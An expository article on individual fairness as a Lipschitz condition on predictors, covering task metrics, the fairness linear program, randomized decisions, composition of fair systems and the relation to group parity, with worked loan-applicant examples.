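# Lipschitz conditions and individual fairness: does bounding a predictor's sensitivity guarantee similar treatment of similar people?

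## What the Lipschitz condition asks of a predictor

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or be arrested again. Researchers use two families of definitions to judge whether such a model is fair. Group fairness compares averages, such as approval rates or error rates, between groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. Individual fairness compares pairs of people and requires that two people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment.

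*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave individual fairness the mathematical form that most later work has kept. (The paper is usually dated to 2012, when it appeared at a conference.) That form is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves a little. Here the inputs are people, so the condition limits how differently a model may treat two of them.

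### Why deleting the attribute or equalising averages falls short

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other features encode the same information. Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings and give a person's online history as an example. An informal study had predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting the profile field that states his orientation hides very little. A redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, a survey by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), describes a medical school's admissions system that learned from old screening decisions. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The system learned to associate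 birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

Ignoring the attribute can also cause mistakes. Suppose that in one group the most talented students study engineering and the less talented study finance, while in the rest of the population the pattern is reversed. An organisation that is unaware of this difference and recruits finance students for their talent will pick the less talented members of the first group. It needs to know which group each student belongs to in order to judge which students are similar.

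The other remedy is statistical parity, also called demographic parity, which requires each outcome to be equally frequent in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender can meet this requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, provided the percentages match. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on the second group, but Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks weak candidates from a minority to build a case against hiring from it later.

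Two other group criteria depend on people's actual outcomes. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In lending, the approval rate among applicants who would repay must be the same in every group, and so must the rate among those who would default. Calibration within groups, as defined in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), requires scores to match actual frequencies in each group. For example, of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.3, about 30% should turn out to have the predicted property.

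These are all averages, and an average can look fair even when one person is treated badly. Makhlouf and colleagues construct an example with ten job applicants, five women and five men, in which the model accepts three of each. The true positive rate is one half and the false positive rate is two thirds for both sexes. Yet the model rejects the woman who has long experience and the highest education level of the ten, while accepting several people with far less education and experience.

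### The metric, the predictor and the bound

The Lipschitz condition requires a task metric, a function d(x, y) that measures how similar persons x and y are for the decision at hand, with a smaller distance meaning they are more alike. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical prognosis, gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look quite different but may have a similar risk of stroke. For a different decision, the same two people might be far apart.

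Dwork and colleagues require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. A metric in the full mathematical sense also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z is never longer than a detour through y, and it gives distance zero only to identical points. Some theorems about the Lipschitz condition use the triangle inequality. Fairness work is better off without the other property, because a lender ought to regard two loan applicants who differ only in race as the same applicant, and d between them should be zero. Mathematicians call a function that allows this a pseudometric, and Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) use that word for the task metric in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*.

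One way to build such a function is to take a weighted sum of the differences between two people's features, with zero weight on the sensitive attributes. That alone does not deal with redundant encodings. If race has zero weight but home address keeps its full weight, people from different neighbourhoods are still far apart, and the model may still treat them differently. Benussi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the remaining weights by how strongly each feature correlates with the sensitive ones. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, √((x−y)ᵀS(x−y)), where the matrix S sets how much each direction in feature space counts and so can account for features that vary together.

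The second ingredient is the predictor. In the founding paper, it is a function M that maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes, from which the decision-maker then draws the outcome. When there are only two outcomes, one number is enough to describe the distribution, so Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, treat a predictor as a function from people to probabilities between 0 and 1. Using probabilities lets treatment change gradually from one person to another. Under the simplest way of comparing outcomes, a definite yes and a definite no are at distance 1, so a predictor that gave only definite answers would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart.

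With a distance D between outcome distributions, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

A pair that breaks the inequality is a violation, and a predictor with even one violation fails the condition. The condition involves no averaging, which is its main difference from the group criteria.

The bound limits how differently a predictor can treat two people, but it doesn't determine which of them is treated better. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a metric based on similarity in creditworthiness. An advertiser that wants customers with good credit and one that wants customers with poor credit can both satisfy the condition under this metric.

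### Three loan applicants

Suppose the task metric puts applicants A and B at distance 0.1, B and C at 0.3, and A and C at 0.4. A lender's predictor approves A with probability 0.7, B with 0.6 and C with 0.2. With two outcomes, the simplest D is the difference between two applicants' approval probabilities.

| Pair | Distance d | Difference in approval probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | passes, exactly at the limit |
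| B and C | 0.3 | 0.4 | violation |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | violation |

C's approval probability is too low given how close C is to A and B. Raising it to 0.3 removes both violations, as does lowering A's to 0.6 and B's to 0.5. The condition gives no reason to prefer either repair.

The check applies to the probabilities, but how the lender uses them also matters. If the lender draws each decision at random with the stated probability, the guarantee carries over to anything that depends only on the outcome drawn. Dwork and colleagues prove this for both of the output distances they use. Many lenders would instead approve everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.65, A gets the loan and B does not, although they are only 0.1 apart and their scores pass the check.

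If the metric puts two people at distance zero, any difference in their outputs violates the Lipschitz condition. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example with six job applicants. Their metric averages the differences in education level and job experience, each divided by the largest such difference in the data. One woman and one man match on both features, so their distance is zero, but the model scores her at 0.9 and him at 0.2. The same model accepts one in three women and one in three men, and it satisfies equalized odds.

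### Two ways to compare outcomes

The difference in approval probability is the two-outcome case of total variation distance, also called statistical distance. For distributions P and Q over any finite set of outcomes a, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

It runs from 0 to 1, and this fixes the scale of the task metric. A pair at distance 1 or more is under no constraint, since no two distributions can be further apart than that. Whoever writes the metric must therefore put very similar people close to 0 and very dissimilar people close to 1. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a weakness, and offer a second distance that compares ratios. The relative ℓ∞ distance is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two distributions disagree about any outcome:

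D_∞(P, Q) = max over a of log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

This measure of distance between outputs has no upper limit, so the task metric needs none either. A task-metric distance well below 1 means two people are similar, while a distance well above 1 only weakly limits how differently the predictor can treat them.

The choice of distance matters for rare outcomes. Approval probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20 differ by 0.18, as do 0.50 and 0.68, so both pairs have the same total variation distance. Under the relative distance, the first pair is about 2.3 apart, because one person's chance is ten times the other's, while the second pair is about 0.45 apart. If one person is certain to be refused and another has any chance of approval, the relative distance between them is infinite, so the pair violates the condition for any finite d.

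The relative distance is never smaller than total variation, so a predictor that satisfies the condition under the relative distance also satisfies it under total variation with the same d, but one that satisfies it under total variation may violate it under the relative distance. For the three applicants, the relative distances are about 0.29, 1.10 and 1.25, and with the metric unchanged every pair violates the condition, including A and B. The metric's distances would have to be nearly 3.7 times as large for all three pairs to satisfy it. A task metric is therefore incomplete unless the output distance is also specified.

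### The constant L and the ε-δ variant

Later authors usually write the condition with a multiplier. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) write it as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L·d(x, y), where L is a positive number. The smallest L for which this holds is the predictor's Lipschitz constant. The founding paper in effect fixes L at 1, so the metric alone sets the scale. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) follows that convention and defines a model as individually fair if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

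For a finite set of people, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output difference to distance. The three applicants give ratios of 1, 4/3 and 5/4, so L is 4/3. If two people at distance zero receive different outputs, as in the sample of six job applicants, no finite L works. The constant is meaningful only relative to the units of d, since doubling every distance halves it. A regulator who learns that a model has L = 2 can conclude nothing about its fairness without knowing what a distance of 0.1 stands for. Setting L is a value judgement as much as a technical one.

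*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) describes a local version of the condition, which applies the bound only to pairs of people within a chosen radius of each other. With a radius of 0.2, the lender's predictor passes because A and B are the only pair left to check.

Another variant uses two fixed thresholds instead of a bound that grows with distance. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) call a model fair if any two people within distance ε of each other receive outputs within δ of each other, a condition known as ε-δ individual fairness. They let each set of features have its own distance threshold. For instance, an unlimited threshold on sex and a threshold of zero on everything else gives the familiar test of whether changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision.

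For a single choice of ε and δ, the Lipschitz form implies the two-threshold form but not the reverse, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues present them as equivalent. A predictor with constant L satisfies the two-threshold form for every ε, with δ equal to L times ε. A predictor that satisfies the two-threshold form for one ε may still give two people at distance zero outputs that differ by as much as δ, and its outputs for people further apart than ε are not constrained at all. The lender passes with both thresholds at 0.1. With both at 0.3, the pair B and C fails, while A and C, at distance 0.4, fall outside the test. Benussi and colleagues more accurately call the two-threshold form a slight variation on the Lipschitz property, and note that its users have to examine how the result changes with ε and δ.

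### What always passes, and who was to write the metric

A predictor that gives everyone the same probabilities satisfies the condition under any metric, because its outputs never differ. Examples include a lender that approves nobody and one that decides each application by a coin toss. Constant predictors also satisfy statistical parity and equalized odds, but they can be calibrated within groups only if the groups have the same underlying repayment rate. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the task becomes interesting only when fairness is combined with accuracy. Dwork and colleagues do this by seeking the predictor with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

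The Lipschitz condition depends on the metric d, and in the founding paper Dwork and colleagues were clear that the decision-maker should not define it. Their running example came from a 2010 newspaper report on a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a credit card company used to decide which cards to show them. They distrusted the company, so they expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to continual revision. Ideally the metric would capture who is truly similar to whom, and failing that, it would be the best approximation society could agree on. Within the limits set by the metric, the company could pursue whatever customers it liked.

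The guarantee depends on someone other than the model's owner choosing the metric. A lender that could choose its own metric could define the distance between two applicants as the difference between its model's outputs for them. This is a valid pseudometric, and the model would pass with no violations. Researchers have nonetheless moved away from the public metric. Benussi and colleagues assign the metric to a domain expert in their definition but then use metrics learned from data, and Zhao and Ng measure similarity in a standardised form of the data on which their model is trained. Dwork and colleagues had named access to a justified metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Fifteen years later, Benítez-Peña and colleagues still find individual fairness much rarer than group fairness in deployed systems, and they attribute its slow uptake to the difficulty of specifying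 a metric.

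## What is proved when the metric and the people are known

Suppose a lender has a complete list of its applicants and a metric that gives the distance between any two of them. It can then compute the predictor that serves it best among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues showed that finding this predictor is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns.

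### The fairness linear program

The program needs a loss function ℓ(x, a), which states what it costs the decision-maker to give outcome a to person x. The unknowns are the probabilities μₓ(a) with which each person x receives each outcome a. The decision-maker chooses them to

minimise the average over all people x of Σ μₓ(a)·ℓ(x, a),

subject to D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

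with each person's probabilities at least 0 and adding up to 1. When there are two outcomes and D is total variation, a pair contributes two linear inequalities, one for each direction in which the approval probabilities might differ. Under the relative distance, the constraint becomes μₓ(a) ≤ e^d(x, y)·μᵧ(a) for each outcome, which is also linear because d(x, y) is a known number. A solution always exists, since a constant predictor meets every constraint.

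In the founding paper's advertising example, a trusted data owner, the tracking network, runs this program. The company that wants customers only supplies its losses.

The three loan applicants, at distances of 0.1 (A and B), 0.3 (B and C) and 0.4 (A and C), serve as a small example. The lender wants to approve A and B and reject C, and each mistake adds 1 to its loss. If the approval probabilities are a, b and c, its expected total loss is (1 − a) + (1 − b) + c. With no fairness constraint, the lender approves A and B and rejects C, so its loss is 0.

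Under total variation, b can exceed c by at most 0.3, so (1 − b) + c is at least 0.7 whatever A receives. The lender's loss is therefore at least 0.7 under any predictor that satisfies the condition. The table gives the best a and b for several values of c.

| C's probability | B's | A's | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
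| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Raising c by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the lender's loss on C but lets both a and b rise by 0.01, so the lender benefits from raising c until A is certain of approval, at c = 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the added loss on C equals the gain on B, so every value in that range is optimal. Beyond 0.7, raising c brings no further gain. The lender therefore gives C, whom it wanted to reject, at least a 60% chance of approval.

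This result depends on the losses and the choice of output distance. If a bad loan costs the lender more than twice as much as a missed good one, the best solution is the first row of the table, where C is always refused and A and B are more likely to be refused than approved. With equal losses and the relative distance, the lender minimizes its loss by always approving all three applicants, which gives a loss of 1.

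The program's size grows polynomially with the number of people and outcomes, so it is tractable in theory. In practice it can be very large, because each pair of people adds a constraint and a million applicants form about 500 billion pairs. The solution covers only the people on the list, and extending it to anyone else is a separate problem. Dwork and colleagues also use the same program with a different objective to bound how far the average outcomes of two groups can differ.

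### Differential privacy and the exponential mechanism

To avoid solving such a large program, Dwork and colleagues borrowed a method from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing the people in the data. A procedure that answers questions about a database is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. This is a special case of the Lipschitz condition under the relative distance, with databases in place of people and the distance between two databases equal to ε times the number of records in which they differ. A private procedure must treat similar databases similarly and still give the analyst useful answers, just as a fair predictor must treat similar applicants similarly and still be useful to the lender.

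They borrowed the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar devised in 2007. It replaces each person x with a person y drawn at random from the same population, with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so closer people are more likely to be drawn. The decision-maker then treats x as if x were y. The loss is the distance between x and y, and the method doesn't require solving an optimisation problem.

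This mechanism satisfies the condition under the relative distance only up to a factor of two, which the founding paper omits. The weights e^(−d(x, y)) change slowly enough from one person to the next, but dividing them by their sum to get probabilities can add to the change, because the sum also differs between people. Of the three applicants, A and C are 0.4 apart, but the mechanism gives them distributions about 0.47 apart. *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010) gives the general bound with the factor of two. Halving the exponent, to −d(x, y)/2, restores the guarantee and changes the results on loss only by constants.

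How far the mechanism moves people depends on how crowded the metric space is. If a person has many others at a moderate distance, the mechanism will probably replace that person with one of them, even though each is an unlikely choice. Dwork and colleagues measure crowding by the doubling dimension, the smallest k such that the people within any distance R of someone fit into 2ᵏ balls of radius R/2. It is about 1 for points on a line, and in Euclidean space it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

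They prove that if k is bounded and no two people are closer than some fixed distance, the average loss is bounded by a constant, however large the population. The probability of any particular replacement at distance r falls like e^(−r), while the number of people within r grows only like a power of r, so distant replacements add only a bounded amount to the average loss. The constant grows quickly with k, though. They describe this growth as exponential, and the expression in their proof also contains a factorial.

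They also prove that, for some populations, the average loss of every predictor of this type must grow at least linearly with k. Suppose people move very little on average. In a suitable population, a typical person x has roughly 4ᵏ others within distance k who are well separated from one another. Most of these people must land near where they started with probability at least 1/2. The Lipschitz condition then requires x to land near each of them with probability at least e^(−k)/2. Since 4ᵏ grows faster than eᵏ, these probabilities add up to more than 1 for large k, which is impossible.

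Dwork and colleagues left open whether the exponential upper bound could be improved. Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (*Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff*, 2024) studied the same inequality under the name metric privacy, and measured loss for the worst-off person instead of the average. For a ball in n-dimensional space, they found that the smallest achievable loss is proportional to n/L, up to the size of the ball. Their general theorem covers connected spaces (those that do not fall into separate pieces) and implies a loss of order k/L when the doubling dimension is k. In such spaces, fairness does not require exponential loss, and the 2011 lower bound has the right order. A finite list of applicants is not a connected space, so the theorem does not settle that case directly.

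### From fair probabilities to decisions

The linear program and the exponential mechanism both produce probabilities, but an applicant receives a decision. A cut-off can separate two similar people however close their scores are, as it did A and B. With a cut-off at 0.5, scores of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite decisions.

This is consistent with the founding paper's lemma on post-processing, which covers any further step that uses only the outcome drawn. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose a company sends an offer to some customer categories and nothing to the others. A person gets the offer exactly when their category is on the company's list, so two people's probabilities of getting it can differ by no more than the distance between their distributions over categories. If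 the company's rule is itself random, the argument holds for each possible result of its random choices.

A cut-off applied to the score does not fit this description, because its input is the probability itself. Calling the score the outcome does not save the lemma, because two different scores are then two different certain outcomes, at total variation distance 1, and the predictor violates the condition before anyone applies a cut-off. The guarantee therefore holds when the data owner gives a company only a drawn category, but the company can undo the protection if it receives the underlying probabilities.

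Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that when loan applicants can pay to raise their scores, a fixed cut-off violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant L. People just within reach of the cut-off pay and are approved, while people slightly further away do not try, so the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 between people who are arbitrarily close. Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the cut-off at random from a distribution spread out enough that the chance of it falling between two applicants is at most proportional to the gap between their scores. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the metric is the difference in scores, the lender must draw the cut-off uniformly from the whole range when L = 1, but can use a band 0.2 wide when L = 5. A linear program finds which of the allowed distributions gives the fewest errors.

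The usual alternative, a lottery for each applicant, can give similar applicants different decisions. If two applicants each have a 0.5 probability of approval and the lender draws their decisions independently, the decisions differ half the time. The condition permits this because it compares only the applicants' probabilities, not their outcomes.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) compared ways of turning probabilities into fixed yes-or-no rules in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. An earlier procedure used hash functions to give each small cell of the feature space its own pseudo-random cut-off, and they proved that it can give even near-identical people different decisions about half the time. A single random cut-off between 0 and 1, shared by everyone, separates similar people much less often. Two applicants receive different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their probabilities,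 and the chance of that equals the difference between those probabilities. The table shows the chance of different decisions if A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, which satisfy the condition.

| Pair | Distance | Fixed cut-off at 0.65 | Independent draws | Shared random cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 100% | 46% | 10% |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0% | 54% | 30% |
| A and C | 0.4 | 100% | 58% | 40% |

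The shared cut-off makes the number of approvals unpredictable. If a thousand applicants each have probability 0.5 of approval, independent draws approve about 500, while a shared cut-off approves everyone or no one. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that randomly sorts people into buckets and gives each bucket its own cut-off. The probability that two people land in different buckets equals the distance between them. This raises the Lipschitz constant by at most one half, apart from a small rounding term. In their example, the original predictor has L = 1, and there is at least a 75% chance that at least 76% of pairs within distance 0.05 receive the same decision.

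All these guarantees hold only before the draw. Once the lender has fixed a cut-off, two similar people may fall on either side of it and receive different decisions. Wu and colleagues also prove that when people's features vary continuously, drawing from a finite collection of yes-or-no rules cannot exactly satisfy the condition unless every rule treats everyone alike. With N rules, some pairs of people who are arbitrarily close receive different decisions with probability at least about 1/N.

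### Systems built from fair parts

People rarely face only one decision. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, asked what happens when several predictors, each of which satisfies the condition, act on the same people. In one of their examples, two colleges each admit a strong student with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.01, and the metric allows a gap of exactly 0.49. Both students apply to both colleges, which decide independently. What matters to a student is getting in somewhere, and the probabilities of that are

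1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02.

The gap has grown to 0.73, although each college treats the two students as similarly as the metric requires. Applying to more colleges widens the gap at first. It is about 0.93 with six such colleges and does not fall below 0.49 until there are 71, when the weak student also has a reasonable chance of at least one offer.

For two identical colleges, the new gap is the old one multiplied by 2 − (p + q), where p and q are the two students' chances at each college, so the gap grows when p + q is less than 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the problem does not arise if everyone already has at least an even chance of success and the added predictor gives them at least an even chance too. When a person must pass two checks, the gap instead grows when the chances are high. Applicants with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each check have chances of 0.81 and 0.25 of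 passing both, so a gap of 0.4 becomes 0.56.

If two colleges decide independently and each satisfies the condition with L = 1 under the same metric, then admission to at least one of them satisfies it with L = 2. This is because the total variation distance between two pairs of independent outcomes is at most the sum of the separate distances, and admission to at least one college depends only on the pair of outcomes. Privacy losses in differential privacy similarly add up over successive releases.

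The limit is of little use when the predictors serve different tasks with different metrics, because a distance acceptable for one task may be far too large for another. Suppose a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page, and the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the job metric puts them at distance zero, but one is much more likely to buy household goods. If the household-goods advertiser bids on that person with probability 0.8 and on the other with probability 0.2, the job advertisement can reach the first person at most 20% of the time and the second up to 80%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, and any rule for settling ties, some pair of individually fair advertisers violates fairness when they compete, which an audit of each advertiser alone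 would not detect.

The proposed fix first picks one task at random, with the same odds for everyone, and then runs only that task's predictor. This multiplies each person's chance of seeing the job advertisement by the same probability, so the differences between people's chances can only shrink. However, the advertising space sometimes stays empty even though another advertiser would have filled it.

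Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, argue that checking every advertisement against its own metric is too weak within a category and too strict across categories. An employer could split one job advertisement into ten, each with a permitted gap of 0.05, and create a total gap of 0.5. To prevent this, they apply the bound to the combined total for every set of advertisements in a category. Across categories, the original rule could force a platform to show someone fewer credit card offers because an equally creditworthy person prefers daycare advertisements. They instead let people name the categories they care about and require that nobody would see more advertisements from those categories with another person's allocation. Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg (2022), in *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search*, extended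 the auctions to pages with several advertising spaces.

Fairness is harder to achieve when the number of places is fixed, because accepting one candidate affects the others' chances. Dwork and Ilvento show that an employer can fill exactly n places fairly by applying a fair predictor to the candidates in random order, with a rule for filling any places left near the end. No method works if an adversary chooses the order in which candidates arrive and nobody knows how many will come. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) considers a selector that has fair scores but does not know the metric behind them. To guarantee fairness, the selector must keep the difference between any two candidates' chances of selection no larger than the difference between their scores. Choosing at random meets this requirement but ignores the scores, so the paper looks for the most useful selection that meets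 it.

A fair selection can lead to unfair treatment later. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company could give similar candidates equal chances of joining a team, but always put minority candidates on a team with a more qualified colleague. The promotion is then fair within each team, but the minority candidates still miss out on it. The post-processing lemma does not rule this out, because the promotion depends on who else was hired as well as on the candidate's own outcome. In the extreme case, two equally qualified people have the same chance of being hired, but once hired, one is certain of promotion and the other has no chance.

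The repair requires the hiring stage to give similar candidates similar chances of ending up in similar teams. One method flips a coin for each candidate, weighted by a fair score, and starts again if too few candidates succeed. If enough succeed, it picks the team from them at random. This protects candidates as long as the later scoring rule would treat a similar person in the same seat similarly. The company can wait until after hiring to choose its promotion policy, provided the policy meets this condition. For some families of scoring rules, no fair hiring method gives this protection.

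## What is proved about groups

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a predictor can treat any two people, but it sets no target for the average treatment of a group. Small differences between pairs can still add up to a large gap between groups if they all favour the same group. Dwork and colleagues studied the largest possible difference between the average probabilities of an outcome in two groups, S and T, across all predictors that satisfy the condition. If that maximum is zero, the condition guarantees statistical parity between S and T.

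### The earthmover bound

The answer depends on the earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Each group can be thought of as a pile of earth of total weight 1, spread evenly over its members. A transport plan h(x, y) specifies how much earth to move from each person x in S to each person y in T so that the pile for S becomes the pile for T. Under a given plan, the earth travels an average distance of Σ h(x, y)·d(x, y), where d is the task metric. The earthmover distance d_EM(S, T) is the smallest such average over all plans.

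Dwork and colleagues proved that, under total variation,

largest parity gap of any predictor with L = 1 ≤ d_EM(S, T),

with equality if d obeys the triangle inequality and no two people are more than 1 apart. For a predictor with constant L, the bound is L·d_EM(S, T).

The upper bound has a short proof. Treat a transport plan as a way to draw pairs of people, where the pair (X, Y) comes up with probability h(X, Y). Taken alone, X is then a random member of S and Y a random member of T. This is a coupling of the two groups. If f(x) is the probability that person x is approved, then

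E f(X) − E f(Y) = E[f(X) − f(Y)] ≤ E d(X, Y).

The equality holds however the plan pairs people up, because the difference of two averages is the average of the differences. The inequality follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each pair. This argument works for every plan, so the bound holds for the plan that makes the right-hand side smallest. Swapping S and T gives the same bound in the other direction.

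To prove equality, Dwork and colleagues used linear programming duality. Finding the largest gap and finding the transport plan with the smallest average distance are dual problems with the same optimal value, except that the predictor's outputs must also lie between 0 and 1. If no distance exceeds 1, this requirement doesn't change the optimal value, because one can shift all the outputs equally until the smallest is 0, and the largest is then at most 1. Without that assumption, the bound can be loose. For example, if each group is a single person and the two people are at distance 3, the earthmover distance is 3, but their approval probabilities can differ by at most 1.

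The same upper bound holds for the relative distance between outcomes, but it is not tight. If S and T each consist of one person and the two are 0.2 apart, the gap can be as large as 0.2 under total variation, but just under 0.1 under the relative distance. The latter maximum occurs when the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. Dwork and colleagues left an exact formula for the relative distance as an open question.

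The coupling argument also applies to error rates. If S and T contain only the applicants who would repay, it limits the gap in true positive rates. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the argument to accuracy parity, which requires a predictor to have the same average error in each group. If a predictor h has Lipschitz constant L, its absolute error |h(x) − y| changes by at most √(L² + 1) times the distance between two points (x, y), where x is the features and y the outcome. The gap in average error is therefore at most √(L² + 1) times the earthmover distance between the groups' distributions of (x, y). Groups with identical features but different outcomes are far apart by this measure, so the bound may do little to limit the gap in their errors.

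### Two groups on a credit scale

Suppose a lender places every applicant on a credit scale from 0 to 1, and the metric is d(x, y) = |x − y|. Half of group S is at 0.2 and half at 0.6. Half of group T is at 0.4 and half at 0.8.

The plan with the smallest average move takes the people at 0.2 to 0.4 and those at 0.6 to 0.8. Everyone moves 0.2, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. (Moving 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 would give an average distance of 0.4.) The predictor f(x) = x has L = 1 and approves 40% of S and 60% of T, so its gap of 0.2 equals the limit. No plan can have a smaller average move, because the average move under any plan is at least the gap produced by any predictor with L = 1. The predictor f(x) = 1 − x also has L = 1 and produces the same gap in favour of S.

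With L = 3, the limit rises to 0.6. A predictor reaches it by giving probability 0 to applicants at 0.2 and 0.6, and probability 0.6 to those at 0.4 and 0.8. This is an odd way to lend, since applicants at 0.4 are approved more often than those at 0.6. If the approval probability cannot fall as credit improves, the largest gap in this example is 0.5. With L = 5, a predictor can approve everyone in T and nobody in S, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

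Individual fairness thus delivers statistical parity when the earthmover distance between groups is small, which depends on what the metric measures. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the observed space, which holds the measurements. They express the belief that "we're all equal" as a small earthmover distance between groups in the construct space, which is the assumption the theorem needs. Suppose S and T have identical abilities but a biased test marks everyone in S down by 0.2. A metric on ability forces parity, while a metric on test scores permits a gap of 0.2 that comes entirely from the test. If the groups' abilities differ, Friedler and colleagues point out, equalising outcomes gives the more able group worse decisions than its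 abilities warrant. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) attributes the disagreement to such assumptions about the world, though its argument concerns moral principle more than the theorem.

### Parity with unfair treatment of individuals

Parity does not imply the Lipschitz condition either. On the same credit scale, suppose the lender approves everyone at 0.4 and 0.6 and refuses everyone at 0.2 and 0.8. The lender then approves half of each group. But it refuses its strongest applicants and approves people only 0.2 below them, so the Lipschitz constant is 5.

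Dwork and colleagues gave three cases in which parity hides treatment of this kind, including the recruiter who looks for talent among finance students in every group and the firm that deliberately picks weak minority candidates. A milder version of the firm's practice apparently occurs when auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but not whether it invites the best ones.

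The third case, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subgroups. An advertiser shows a product to members of S who are likely to want it and to people outside S who are very unlikely to want it. The advertisement satisfies parity if it reaches the same share of people inside and outside S. Nearly all the clicks then come from S, so a click reveals who belongs to it. Dwork and colleagues also describe an advertiser that wants to reach people with AIDS under a rule requiring parity for HIV-positive people. It can comply by showing the advertisement to people with AIDS and withholding it from other HIV-positive people.

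Criteria based on error rates have a similar weakness. A common way to achieve equalized odds is to adjust a finished model by giving everyone in a certain score range the same chance of approval. In *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, Small and colleagues (2023) point out that the chance then jumps at the edge of the range, so two similar members of the same group can have very different odds. The adjustment may also offer one group odds that no member of another group can get. Small and colleagues replace the jumps with continuous curves, using a Lipschitz constant to limit their steepness, and still satisfy the group criterion.

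### Two clusters of borrowers

When the earthmover distance is large, a predictor can satisfy the Lipschitz condition while treating most of one group worse. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a loan advertisement. Group S makes up a tenth of the population. The metric, which reflects something like credit scores, splits people into two clusters. Each person is very close to everyone in their own cluster and very far from everyone in the other. Nine tenths of S fall in the lower cluster, along with an equal number of people from T. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows:

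| Cluster | Terms shown | Group S | Group T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower credit | worse | 90 | 90 |
| Higher credit | better | 10 | 810 |

If the clusters are at distance 1 and people within a cluster are at distance 0, showing each cluster its own terms satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Yet 90% of S sees the worse terms, compared with 10% of T. This gap of 0.8 equals the earthmover distance between S and T, because matching T's distribution requires moving at least 80% of S from the lower cluster to the higher one.

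A hostile lender can exploit this arrangement, even though it may seem fair to give a better offer to people who are more likely to repay. The lender can replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive customers away, and so lose 90% of its possible customers in S but only 10% of those in T. The condition permits this because everyone in the lower cluster receives the same message.

Requiring parity as well would stop the lender, but it would also force the lender to treat everyone alike and ignore credit. If a is the chance of seeing the better terms in the lower cluster and b is the chance in the higher one, parity requires 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b, which holds only if a = b.

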